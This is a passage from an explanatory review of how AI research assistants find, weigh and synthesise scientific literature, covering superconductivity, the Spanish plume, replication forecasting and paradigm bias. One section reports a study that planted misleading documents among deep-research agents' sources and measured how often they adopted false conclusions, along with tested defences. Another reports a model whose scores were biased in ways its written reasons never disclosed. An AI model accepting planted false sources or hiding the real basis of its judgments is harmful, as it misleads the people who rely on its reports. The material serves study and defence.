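An assistant could also remove copies before the model reads anything. Metales and colleagues grouped news reports that appeared to copy each other and showed the model only one from each group. In a test that inserted claims into 15,084 real articles, this reduced the share of copied false claims that phi4 accepted from around 60% to 9%, but it also reduced the share of true claims accepted by 2.4 percentage points. For Llama 3.2, acceptance of copied false claims fell from a similar level to 7%, and acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points.

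Finding the copies is the hard part. Software that compared wording linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of 200 articles that a language model had rewritten. Comparing names, dates and figures caught between 81% and 91% of such rewrites, depending on which model had written them. However, it caught only 17% of the articles that journalists had based on a shared source, because journalists usually add their own details. Scientific reviews do this too, so a review that retells one experiment and adds new references could easily pass as a new source.

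### Misleading documents in deep research

Full research agents have more chances to catch a false claim because they can run further searches and compare the results. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (July 2026), Zhu, Li and colleagues tested whether agents catch such claims. The researchers placed documents supporting a false conclusion among the material available to the agents, without publishing anything on the open web. The study covered 100 research tasks, two open-source agents that each ran on three models, and Google's Gemini Deep Research.

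Without these documents, none of the open-source agents reached the false conclusions. With one document, they adopted the false conclusion in 54.7% of reports on average. The rate was 61.0% with three documents and 58.3% with five, so the first document had most of the effect. The number of documents mattered more for Gemini Deep Research, whose rate rose from 27% with one document to 54% with three and changed little with more.

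These were different documents supporting the same conclusion, so the study, unlike Schuster's experiment, doesn't separate the effect of copies from the effect of seemingly independent sources. Gemini's increase might be a reasonable response to what looked like independent confirmation. The open-source results show a more basic weakness, because removing duplicates can't protect an agent that accepts the first document it reads.

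A source's apparent standing still mattered. The open-source agents adopted 61.0% of the false conclusions when the documents seemed to come from highly authoritative institutions and 46.2% when they seemed to come from obscure ones. Gemini adopted 54% and 8%. An agent that relies this heavily on an institution's name has little protection against a prestigious institution's mistakes, even if it rarely adopts false conclusions from obscure ones.

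The models behind the open-source agents could recognise the documents as misleading. Before the main test, five models with search tools checked every document, and the researchers kept only those that all five identified as false. Three of those models later ran the agents. Checking one document for errors is evidently easier than remembering to check it during a long project.

Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on one of the agents, which had adopted 60% to 76% of the false conclusions, depending on the model. Telling the agent to verify important claims with primary or independent sources reduced this to between 37% and 57%. Having a second agent check the finished report claim by claim reduced it to between 20% and 58%. Using both defences worked best for two of the models, reducing the rate to as low as 15%, but with the third model the agent adopted 62%, more than with either defence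 alone. The second agent searched the same material as the first, so it could find the misleading documents again and take them as confirmation.

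## How assistants handle a disputed scientific literature

Nobody knows the right answer in a live scientific dispute, whereas researchers who plant misleading documents know which conclusion is false. The best available test is therefore to have specialists grade an assistant's answers about their own field. Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues did this in *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (2025) for the cause of high-temperature superconductivity, one of the longest-running disputes in physics.

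### A dispute about what experiments mean

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, usually only when it is extremely cold. In 1986 physicists found a copper-based ceramic that did so at a surprisingly high temperature, and related compounds, called cuprates, work at up to about −140°C. In ordinary superconductors, vibrations of the atoms bind electrons into pairs, but this mechanism can't account for such high temperatures. Physicists have proposed many alternatives, but each explains at best part of the experimental results.

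In the 5-HTTLPR dispute, the early findings failed to replicate. Cuprate results can conflict even when they do replicate, because existing theories can't account for all of them, so checking sample sizes helps little. A reader has to know what each technique can detect, whether an effect occurs in all cuprates or only one family, and which early conclusions physicists later abandoned. According to Guo and colleagues, only people with long experience in the field may know this.

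Twelve such experts wrote 67 questions for the test. Some have agreed answers, such as the composition at which a certain electronic transition occurs in one cuprate, while others concern contested theories. The experts also recommended 15 review articles. The researchers collected the papers that these reviews cited and added 28 recent experimental papers, because the newest review dated from 2020. A language model classified 1,726 of the resulting 3,279 papers as experimental, and those 1,726 became the test's curated library.

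Four of the six systems in the test searched the web: ChatGPT running GPT-4o, Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini Advanced Pro 1.5. The other two answered from the library. One was Google's NotebookLM, which answers from documents a user supplies, and the other was a system the researchers built. Nine experts gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for balance, completeness, brevity and supporting evidence, without knowing which system had written it.

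NotebookLM scored highest for balance, completeness and evidence, with a statistically significant lead over each web system on all three. The researchers' own system had the same papers as NotebookLM but wasn't significantly better than any web system on completeness. Judging by the published p-values, it also trailed NotebookLM on evidence by more than ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini did. Good papers were therefore not enough to produce good answers, and the researchers blame their system's simple method of retrieving text.

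NotebookLM's instructions may also explain part of its lead. The researchers told it to summarise the major points of view and to prefer experiments to theories, and they told their own system to offer different points of view. They describe no such instructions for the web systems. A system told to present several perspectives will probably score better on balance, whatever sources it uses.

### What the curators had already judged

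Choosing the library was itself a judgement about sources. The experts picked reviews they trusted, and those reviews were already selective about which papers they cited. This selection removed the fringe theories and popular articles that the web systems sometimes cited before NotebookLM received any questions. NotebookLM's scores are good evidence that an assistant benefits from this filtering, but they don't show that an assistant could do the filtering itself.

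The curators solved only part of Goldman's problem. They decided which researchers were competent enough to read, but the library still contained papers by competent researchers who contradicted each other, and papers whose conclusions later work had overturned. NotebookLM had to choose between these papers by itself, and some of its worst mistakes were in those choices.

A curated library also has its curators' blind spots. At least four of the 15 reviews have authors who also worked on the study, so the same small group helped choose the reading, write the questions and grade the answers. Its members are among the leading experts on cuprates, so there may be no better standard. But a high grade means an answer covered what this group considers important, and a physicist from a rival school might have graded it differently.

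The source of the reading list matters more when a field has split into camps. If the builders of an assistant ask only one camp for a list, they may decide the dispute in that camp's favor before the assistant reads anything. It would be safer to ask each camp for its own list and record which camp recommended each paper. A young field may not have 15 reviews to start from, and its most experienced members may disagree about who belongs in it.

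Experts can also help without choosing every paper. *SciLitBench* (2026) tested 22 open-weight models on systematic reviews, in which researchers screen thousands of papers for relevance. Giving the models explicit rules for including and excluding papers improved their screening of titles and abstracts by 28.8%, on a measure that penalises missed papers more than needless inclusions. Explanations written by researchers improved the screening of full papers by 15%. Experts can write rules in much less time than they would need to compile a complete library, and outsiders can inspect the rules for bias.

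### Mistakes that took an expert to notice

One of the 67 questions concerned the symmetry of the electron pairs in cuprates. Pairing can be s-wave, where the electrons bind with the same sign in every direction, or d-wave, where the sign changes with direction and the binding vanishes along certain lines. NotebookLM correctly answered that most evidence favours d-wave pairing. But it also presented early evidence for s-wave pairing in one group of cuprates as a current point of view, although later papers in its library had revised that conclusion.

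NotebookLM found papers on both sides and mentioned that other evidence pointed to d-wave pairing, but it missed the order of events. Two papers may disagree because researchers are still divided or because one paper corrects the other's mistake, and an assistant that gives each a bullet point makes these cases look the same. The experts noted that NotebookLM sometimes went too far in presenting competing views. A test that rewards balance can encourage this.

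The same answer cited neutron scattering as evidence about pairing symmetry. According to the experts, that technique doesn't measure pairing symmetry, and none of the papers in the answer's reference list mentioned neutron scattering. A careful outsider could have found the citation error by opening the papers, but only someone who knew the technique would have noticed the error about what it measures.

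Such errors are easy to overlook in ordinary evaluations. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to examine a model's answers about papers the scientists had written. One answer described how engineers had tested an array of microphones but left out the main early test. The scientist who had written the paper recognised this as a chronological error, because most of the later improvements came from that test. A model developer who read the same answer noted only that it lacked detail.

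The cuprate systems also missed papers that didn't contain the expected words. Some physicists explain cuprates by a quantum critical point, a composition at which the material would change phase even at absolute zero. The experts listed ten kinds of evidence that a full answer should cover, including a peak in heat capacity and kinks in ultrasound measurements, but the best answers covered only a few. The library contained relevant papers, but they never used the phrase "quantum critical point", and the systems were matching text. A physicist knows which measurements bear on the theory even when a paper doesn't mention it, so finding the right papers can require expertise in the subject as well as a good search engine.

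A third common failure of the web systems was presenting speculation as accepted science. They cited unreviewed preprints and popular articles, and sometimes repeated a theorist's interpretation of an experiment without saying that it was speculative. Venugopalan and Kim (2026), two of the researchers, add in their summary, *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions*, that the models often failed to recognise when later work had disproved a hypothesis. A confident tone made these mistakes harder for a newcomer to notice.

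None of the systems could properly read a graph. They relied on each paper's text, so in a dispute they accepted the authors' interpretation of their own data. An expert can look at the same graph and disagree with the authors.

The researchers collected these answers in December 2024, and the models behind them are now long out of date, so the scores are best treated as history. The mistakes are still useful because they suggest checking whether newer systems can find the right papers and tell how much each one should count.

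### Finding the papers

In summer 2026, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues tested these two abilities separately for *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026). They used a published review of the Spanish plume, a flow of warm, dry air associated with severe storms in western Europe. Meteorologists disagree about where the air comes from and use the name for different things. The human reviewers had found 102 articles containing the phrase, published from 1968 to 2023. Only 18 discussed the plume in any depth, and the rest mentioned it in passing.

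Five tools searched for articles containing the phrase and together found 57 of the 102. Codex, an OpenAI coding agent that can also browse the web, found 42. ChatGPT Deep Research found 40, Gemini Deep Research named 16, Anthropic's Claude Code found 15 and Claude's web interface found 7.

Much of this failure came from limited access to journals. When the researchers signed in to a university library, Codex found 82 articles and Claude Code found 79. The login gave the agents access to subscription journals and also got them past some websites that had been blocking them. One publisher makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's automated requests, so without the login Claude Code found none of the publisher's 11 articles. Codex, which was not blocked, found 8.

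These gaps were systematic. At least one tool found 78% of the articles from 2020 onwards, but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. The share of articles found also varied greatly between journals. If one side of a dispute publishes mainly in journals that block automated readers, an assistant will underrepresent that side for reasons unrelated to its evidence. The reader might see only that the other side seems to have more support.

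Giving an agent access to a library is much easier than getting it to judge relevance as a physicist would. The Spanish plume search doesn't show whether newer agents can do this, because every target article contained the exact phrase they were looking for, whereas the cuprate systems failed on papers that lacked the search phrase.

A broader test suggests that agents still miss a lot. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 deep research agents broad questions and measured how much of the relevant knowledge their reports covered, in both range of topics and detail. The best agent scored 57% overall. The researchers built their checklist from Wikipedia, so the score mostly reflects coverage of well-documented knowledge and is weak evidence of whether agents find obscure papers that could decide a dispute.

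### How much one result should count

Researchers can test how well a model weighs evidence, separately from how well it searches, by giving it all the evidence. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* Their benchmark contains 96,000 biological hypotheses, such as that a particular drug makes a gene more active in one line of cancer cells. Others concern genes that cancer cells need to grow and genetic variants linked to human traits. An experiment tested each hypothesis directly, but the model isn't given the result. It receives up to 16 results from other experiments, some closely related and some irrelevant, and estimates the probability that the hidden experiment supported the hypothesis.

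In one part of the study, the researchers revealed the results one at a time and measured how far each one moved the model. The measure is the change in log odds:

weight of evidence = ln(odds after the result) − ln(odds before it)

Igoe and colleagues convert this to decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the odds changed. Suppose a model moves from 50% to 80% after reading a result. Its odds have risen from 1:1 to 4:1, so the result had a weight of 10 × log₁₀(4), or about 6 decibans. Even a move from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the odds, for a weight of about 3 decibans. For a model that updates correctly, the factor by which the odds change is the result's likelihood ratio, the same quantity that determines how much an expert's endorsement should count.

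The table shows how well the models' probabilities matched the hidden results when given 2 to 16 pieces of evidence. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The last column gives the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen supported hypothesis above an unsupported one.

| Model | Brier score | Ranks the pair correctly |
|---|---|---|
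| Always answering 50% | 0.250 | 50% |
| Qwen3, answering directly | 0.334 | 66% |
| Qwen3, reasoning first | 0.297 | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 75% |
| Ibis0, answering directly | 0.193 | 77% |
| Ibis0, reasoning first | 0.207 | 73% |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 82% |

The researchers trained versions of Qwen3 on this task and named them Ibis0. The general models could tell stronger hypotheses from weaker ones, but their probabilities were worse than answering 50% every time.

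That result is less damning than it sounds, because the general models mostly gave probabilities that were too low, and in real laboratories low probabilities would often be right. Only about 9% of the measurements in the drug dataset show a significant effect, whereas the researchers selected hypotheses so that half were supported. Telling the models to start from 50% modestly improved their calibration but made their rankings worse. On the human genetics questions, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.202, clearly better than a constant guess.

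The size of the models' updates is a fairer test of how well they weigh evidence, because Igoe and colleagues compared updates that began from similar probabilities. Every model overreacted. Qwen3 answering directly was the worst, with updates about eight times too large in decibans. It might, for example, move from 50% to 86% after a result that justified only 56%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 overreacted less, but the best version of Ibis0 did better still, with updates close to the right size. Random variation in the answers makes the overreaction look somewhat larger than it is.

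Biologists had also ranked the types of evidence by relevance, and the models followed this ranking only loosely. On the drug questions, Claude Opus 5 gave too much weight to broad summaries of a drug's effects across the genome and less to specific measurements of the gene in question. All the models gave too little weight to results from other drugs that work the same way. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that the biologists' ranking could be wrong in places.

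Training greatly improved the scores, but part of the improvement was specific to each subject. When the researchers trained the classifier on two kinds of biology and tested it on the third, it kept most of its improvement in calibration but essentially none of its improvement in telling supported hypotheses from unsupported ones. It had learned how confident to be in general, but not which evidence matters in a new subject. This is discouraging for unsettled fields, which don't have thousands of checked answers for training.

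The benchmark is also simpler than a real dispute. Each piece of evidence is a short, structured summary, and a single experiment determines the right answer. The task never requires judging whether a technique measures what its users believe it measures, though real disputes are often about this.

### Writing the synthesis

Al Kalbani and colleagues ran a more realistic test of how assistants weigh the literature. They gave Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM all 102 articles on the Spanish plume, so that no tool could fail by missing a paper. The tools first had to classify how each article used the term. All three recognised the 18 articles that discussed the plume in depth, but Codex classified 79% of the passing mentions as substantial discussions, NotebookLM 77% and Claude Code 40%. A tool that makes this mistake will count many authors as informed supporters of a claim they merely repeated.

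Each tool then wrote a critical synthesis on ten themes, including the origin of the air, points of agreement and points of dispute. The instructions addressed many of the problems found in earlier experiments. The tools had to cite a page for every claim and give analytical studies more weight than passing mentions. They were not to present unsupported claims as facts because they were often repeated, or to call anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrated it.

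Two experts rated the results from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had written each one. Reviewer A had led the human review, and Reviewer B was an independent specialist in severe storms.

| Tool | Accuracy (A) | Insight (A) | Accuracy (B) | Insight (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Codex | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Claude Code | 4.3 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 2.5 |

Both reviewers rated every synthesis higher for accuracy than for insight. They disagreed about which tool was best, and gave exactly the same rating only 24% of the time. Each tool also wrote only one synthesis, and a tool's reports can vary considerably between runs, so the ranking is weak evidence of which tool is better.

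The low ratings for insight may partly reflect the instructions, which penalised unsupported statements but did not reward good interpretation. A tool could follow such instructions by attributing every claim to its source, without judging between the papers.

All three tools overstated how much the literature agreed. NotebookLM wrote of "absolute consensus", despite the explicit instruction about consensus. One synthesis also wrongly described the plume as warm, moist air. The 1968 paper that first described the mechanism has warm, dry air above a moist layer, but several later articles make the same mistake as the synthesis. The tool had read both the original paper and these later articles. To avoid the error, it needed to recognise that the original was a better authority on the definition.

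Claude Code cited all 18 substantial articles, but it cited 79 articles altogether. Al Kalbani and colleagues argue that a review that cites everything "has not made the judgment a review is for." Codex cited only 27 articles and left out 5 of the 18.

A model can also notice a disagreement and still fail to report it. In *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash checked claims against sets of documents and was right 93% of the time about whether the documents conflicted. The researchers then gave other models contradictory web pages on 100 contentious questions. About 51% of the claims in GPT-5.4 Mini's answers were supported by some pages and contradicted by others, and asking for a balanced answer reduced this only to 50%. Acknowledging the disagreement would have lowered this share, because the researchers counted a page as supporting a claim if it supported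 any part of that claim. The two tasks used different models, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that an assistant should check for conflicts as a separate step before it writes.

Medicine allows a stricter test because models' conclusions can be compared with those of published meta-analyses. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) gave models the right studies and asked them to write the conclusion. The best model scored 3.17 out of 5. When given factually wrong evidence, every model tested wrote a coherent but false conclusion based on it.

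Reading a single paper carefully is difficult for people too. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared AI models with a human evaluator on research into microbes and cancer. The human found 13 contradictions within papers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash caught just one of these, and the other models caught none. But GPT-5 found five contradictions that the human had missed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found three, so using both a human and a model would have caught more than using either alone.

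### What has changed since 2024

Grading the cuprate answers took so much of the experts' time that Guo and colleagues don't expect the method to keep up with new models. Some experts noticed that later models handled text better but still thought the models couldn't retrieve the right graphs.

The closest follow-up in the same field, *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026), addresses a different question. The researchers had a language model read nearly 18,000 highly cited papers on superconductivity and score how strongly each supported nine proposed mechanisms. About 5,400 papers supported at least one. The results matched much of what physicists already know, such as which mechanisms they associate with which materials. The results changed little when the researchers reworded the instructions, and somewhat more when they switched models.

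This is a more informative summary of opinion than a vote count because it separates the materials and the kinds of evidence, but it can't show which mechanism is right. Cheng and colleagues selected papers by citations and point out that a mechanism with fewer papers isn't necessarily wrong. Stable results across prompts show that the model reads the literature consistently, which it could do even if most of the literature were mistaken.

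The evidence that assistants can find relevant papers is moderately encouraging. In 2026, an agent with a library login found about 80% of a known literature, and none of the scored searches returned an invented article. These studies did not test whether agents can now find papers that bear on a theory without naming it, which was the harder part of the problem in 2024.

Assistants show less sign of progress in weighing evidence. Some of the faults that experts found in the cuprate answers from 2024 reappeared in the Spanish plume syntheses, even though those tools had newer models, every relevant paper and explicit instructions. However, Igoe and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked hypotheses better than the smaller Qwen3, so stronger models may be somewhat better judges of evidence. All of these tests used models available by the summer of 2026, and developers have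 released considerably stronger ones since.

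## Whether models can be trained to judge research quality

The Ibis0 models learned from thousands of checked answers, which an unsettled field doesn't have. Training a model to judge research in such a field requires some other record of which work is good. Journal decisions and scientists' ratings are the obvious candidates, because both exist in large numbers. Models can learn to predict both, but this makes them better research assistants only if journals and raters tend to favour correct work.

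### Learning from journal decisions

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, tested whether models can predict the prestige of the journal an idea will appear in. The management specialists among the three sorted 19 management journals into four tiers, and the team took 120 recent articles, 30 from each tier. They reduced each article to a short pitch that gave its question and theoretical framing but left out the methods, results and names. People and models then had to pick each pitch's tier.

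| Who judged the pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| 11 frontier models, on average | 31.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 11 | 38.8% |
| 174 junior researchers, individually | 31.7% |
| The junior researchers, by majority vote | 40.8% |
| 48 journal editors and board members, individually | 36.2% |
| The editors and board members, by majority vote | 41.6% |
| Four fine-tuned models | 55.0% to 59.2% |

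Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a task, in this case 4,479 management pitches labelled with their tiers. The most accurate fine-tuned model had only 4 billion parameters. Gong and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning in seven other social sciences, where the best fine-tuned model's accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. GPT-5.5's accuracy averaged 30.9% across all eight fields.

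The frontier models failed partly because they rarely gave low grades. Six of the 11 never put a pitch in the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier. The models did much better when they only had to pick the higher-tier pitch from a pair. GPT-5.2 was right 78.7% of the time, and fine-tuning raised GPT-4.1 from 76.0% to 84.3%. Since models could already rank ideas fairly well without fine-tuning, much of its benefit probably came from teaching them where journals set the cutoffs between tiers.

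The human scores are also not as bad as they look. The correct answer was the journal's tier, so an editor who thought a top journal had published a weak idea got no credit for saying so. The pitches left out the findings, so nobody could judge whether they were true. The test measures how well someone can predict what journals of each rank will publish. That skill would help an author choose where to submit a paper, but it is weak evidence of an ability to tell which side of a dispute is right.

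The models also did worse on articles from a different period or field than the ones they were trained on. A model trained on journals' decisions on management research from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the new articles, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent decisions. Gong and colleagues think journals' standards rose between the two periods, though the journals' tastes may also have changed. Models trained on management research averaged only 32.4% to 37.9% in the other fields.

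### Learning from scientists' ratings

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked scientists directly for their opinions of AI-generated hypotheses. They had 26 language models propose hypotheses based on the background of recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and sent five to each preprint's authors. The 6,749 scientists who took part returned 25,139 sets of ratings, which covered each hypothesis's novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and how willing they would be to adopt it.

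The researchers used these ratings to train a reward model, which gives each idea a numerical score. They started from the Bradley–Terry rule, which converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(scientist rates A above B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training raises the score of the idea the scientist preferred, and separates the two scores more when the scientist's ratings differed more. The table shows how often the trained models and some alternatives picked the idea the scientist preferred.

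| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model for biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained model for social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B, a general reward model | 47% | 51% | 51% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, rating ideas one at a time | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, comparing two ideas directly | 61% | 59% | 61% |

The trained models have 14 billion parameters, about half as many as the general reward model, but beat it by 11 to 22 percentage points. Their lead over o4-mini Deep Research fell to between 3 and 8 points when it compared two ideas directly, although its answers then changed when the researchers reworded the question. As with the management pitches, the untrained models did worse partly because they were grading ideas one at a time.

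Accuracy of 60–69% may be close to the best anyone could expect. Bao and colleagues examined 26,731 conference submissions and found that two reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better only 61% of the time.

A model's accuracy depends heavily on which ratings it is trained on. A model trained only on novelty ratings, from scientists in all the fields, predicted biologists' probability ratings 49% of the time, no better than chance, while one trained only on probability ratings did so 70% of the time. Developers who want an assistant to judge which claims are true should therefore not train it on novelty ratings.

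Social scientists rated the models' ideas as less novel, less feasible and less probable than scientists in other fields did. Senior social scientists were also less willing than junior ones to adopt ideas of the same rated quality, and this gap was much wider than in other fields. Bao and colleagues suggest that language models do badly in social science because they tend to reproduce the usual answer, and a field with competing interpretations often has no usual answer. They didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, models will have the same trouble in other unsettled fields.

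The scientists also rated ideas that resembled their own as more likely to be true. This may be partly justified, since they had just studied the question and knew their results. In a divided field, though, a rating of "probably true" depends partly on which camp the rater belongs to.

### Rival schools in sociology

Sociology has many such camps. Positivists think science can objectively measure regularities in social life, while interpretivists think no observer is neutral and study how people create meaning in everyday situations. Each camp has its own paradigm, a shared set of assumptions and methods. *Can ChatGPT be a good follower of academic paradigms?* (Thelwall, Schroeder and Dhanda, 2025) tested whether ChatGPT's quality scores favour one paradigm over its rival.

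Researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the titles and abstracts of 1,490 articles from eight pairs of competing paradigms and asked it to score them from one to four stars, using the guidelines for the UK's national research assessment. With neutral instructions, the two sides of most pairs got similar scores. Telling the model to follow an article's own paradigm made little difference. Telling it to follow the rival paradigm lowered the scores, and telling it both to follow the rival paradigm and to oppose the article's own produced the lowest average for 14 of the 16 paradigms.

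Only 66% of a sample of these articles belonged to the right paradigm, so the researchers ran a second study with 3,940 more carefully selected articles. They described the beliefs in the instructions without naming the paradigms, and told the model to "attach less value" to the rival belief instead of opposing it. Partisan instructions from the rival side still produced the lowest average score for seven of the ten paradigms. Scores fell the most for interpretivist articles when the instructions favored the positivist side.

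The model also wrote a short report on each article. Thelwall and colleagues found no report that gave the article's paradigm as the reason for a low score, so someone who saw only the score and the report could not have detected the bias.

The even scores under neutral instructions are only mildly reassuring. GPT-4o-mini gives most articles three stars, so it may score rival paradigms alike because it barely distinguishes between articles. The results also cover only one small model and one discipline.

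### When the training signal is an opinion

Fine-tuning could produce the same partisanship without anyone writing a partisan instruction. If positivists edit the leading journals, a model trained on those journals' decisions will learn to place interpretivist work in the lower tiers. It will do well on a test like the one for management pitches, because the test's correct answers come from the same journals. Training one of the small models cost about $10 per field, so a camp could also afford to train a judge on its own journals.

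Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their models may inherit a bias towards dominant paradigms. They defend journal decisions by arguing that individual reviewers are erratic, but a field's journals combine thousands of reviews into a much more consistent ranking. The argument holds for random errors, but not for errors that most reviewers share. A model trained on the journals of 2010 would probably have given high marks to pitches about 5-HTTLPR and stress, despite the failed replications.

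Predicting a field's future can have the same problem. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, gave models the literature up to a cutoff date and checked the models' ideas against later papers. Those papers show which ideas researchers chose to pursue, but the ideas may not have been true. In 2003, a model could have done well on such a test by predicting many more studies of 5-HTTLPR.

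A model that imitates experts' opinions isn't necessarily right. In *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) built three AI systems to predict experts' opinions about whether published claims would replicate (hold up in new data). The systems matched the experts' opinions modestly well but couldn't distinguish the claims that replicated from those that didn't.

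Human forecasts in the same programme, SCORE, were much better. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) reports that forecasts collected by two methods were right 76% and 78% of the time on their best measures. The AI systems apparently learned the general pattern of expert opinion but not what made it accurate. SCORE began in 2019, so newer models might do better.

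Makers of commercial tools face the same problem when they try to show that their tools work. Spichak (2026), in *Can AI Judge Study Quality?*, reports on QED Science, which promotes its AI score as more accurate than journal rank. Part of its evidence was that the score correlates with where preprints were later published. The company also sent experts 100 cases in which the score and the journal disagreed. The experts reached a confident verdict in 70 of them and sided with the score in more than 64% of those. The expert comparison is better evidence than the correlation, but it still only tests whether the score agrees with expert opinion.

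### Signs of careful work

Models could instead look for signs of careful work, such as whether other researchers can reproduce a result or whether the authors published their analysis plan in advance. In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, Hullman (2026) argues that these signs aren't general measures of quality either. She distinguishes integrity filtering, which checks that a paper is what it claims to be, from epistemic filtering, which ranks papers by their scientific value. Integrity filtering includes checking that citations exist and that the code produces the reported numbers. Hullman objects when developers treat other signs of rigour as if they could rank papers as reliably as these checks verify integrity.

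Replication doesn't always show whether an effect is real. A real effect can fail to replicate because the studies are too small or measure it badly, and a false one can replicate every time if all the studies share a flaw. For instance, an AI method may beat other methods in every test because the test answers leaked into its training data.

Robustness has a similar problem. Researchers can analyse the same data in hundreds of reasonable ways and calculate how often a result holds, but that fraction is not the probability that the result is true, because nobody picks the analyses at random and experts disagree about which ones are reasonable.

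Hullman also worries that if reviewers reward advance analysis plans, researchers will favour questions that are easy to plan for and do less exploratory work. Copernicus's model of the solar system was at first less accurate than the one it replaced, so a strict filter might have rejected it. The SCORE results support her main point, because different measures of a study's credibility were only weakly related.

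She proposes that developers state which decision a check should improve, and by how much:

value of a check = expected quality of decisions with the check − expected quality without it

She illustrates this with a statistical model fitted to 100 psychology replications. In this model, a reviewer who always trusts the direction of the effect reported in the original study is right 78.3% of the time. Learning whether the study replicated doesn't improve that accuracy, because the reviewer should still trust the direction even after a failed replication. But it does help the reviewer judge whether the effect was large relative to the noise.

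This calculation assumes the reviewer must make a yes-or-no decision. A research assistant can report a probability instead, and a failed replication should lower that probability even if it stays above one half. So a check that has no value to a journal editor could still improve an assistant's report.

The best reply to Hullman is that simple checks catch real errors, and she accepts that AI systems are well suited to integrity checks. When SCORE researchers tried to reproduce the results of 143 papers by repeating the original analysis, 26% did not reproduce even approximately. Some failed because the researchers had to reconstruct the data. When the original authors had shared both data and code, only 9% failed.

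In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had language models reanalyse 180 published studies. They concluded that models can support audits but not replace expert judgement. This seems right, because a failed check is a good reason to examine a paper more closely, but most questions about a paper's quality remain open even if it passes.

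### Learning from outcomes

To avoid learning a community's opinions, a model needs training examples whose right answers don't depend on opinion. AI research has many such examples because researchers routinely test competing methods on the same benchmarks. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas to predict which idea in each pair had worked better. Its accuracy on 1,585 newer pairs rose from about 52% to 77%.

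The researchers also gave 45 of the newer pairs, all about language processing, to human specialists. The system was right on 29, while a majority vote of five specialists was right on 22. This is a small sample, but the system also reached 63.6% accuracy on unpublished ideas, which it couldn't have seen in training. Attaching the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas had little effect on its judgments, whereas journal names strongly affected untrained models.

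Even a small model can learn this task. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to 77.1% accuracy on a similar set of pairs. GPT-5 reached 61.1%. Opinion still has some influence, because researchers choose the benchmarks. A model trained this way can predict which method will score higher on a benchmark, but not whether the benchmark measures anything important.

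Replication results are closer to what an assistant needs in the empirical sciences. In 2025 the Center for Open Science started a competition in which teams used data from past replications to predict the results of new ones. The table combines figures from the center's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* and *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*. The last column shows how much more often claims replicated if they were in the top fifth of the teams' ratings than if they were in the bottom fifth.

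| Round | Claims | Teams that beat a constant forecast of 50% | Gap between top and bottom fifths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 45 points |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 32 points |

After the first round, the organisers released its results for the teams to train on. The second round's claims also came from SCORE, and the predictions improved sharply. The third round used studies of health behaviour, and the predictions got worse. With only 41 claims, the decline could be chance, but the management models also did worse outside the subject they had trained on.

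Even the better predictions are modest evidence. In the third round, 46% of all claims replicated, compared with 61% of those in the top fifth. A rating in the top fifth had a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, so it would raise a 50% probability of replication to about 65%. In the second round, the ratio was about 2.9.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a successful replication. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reported success rates from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen definitions. A model might therefore learn something different depending on which definition it is trained on.

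The other limit is the supply of training examples, since replications are slow and expensive. AI agents may eventually help by running them. The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* describes a test of whether agents can carry out replications and recognise when a claim fails.

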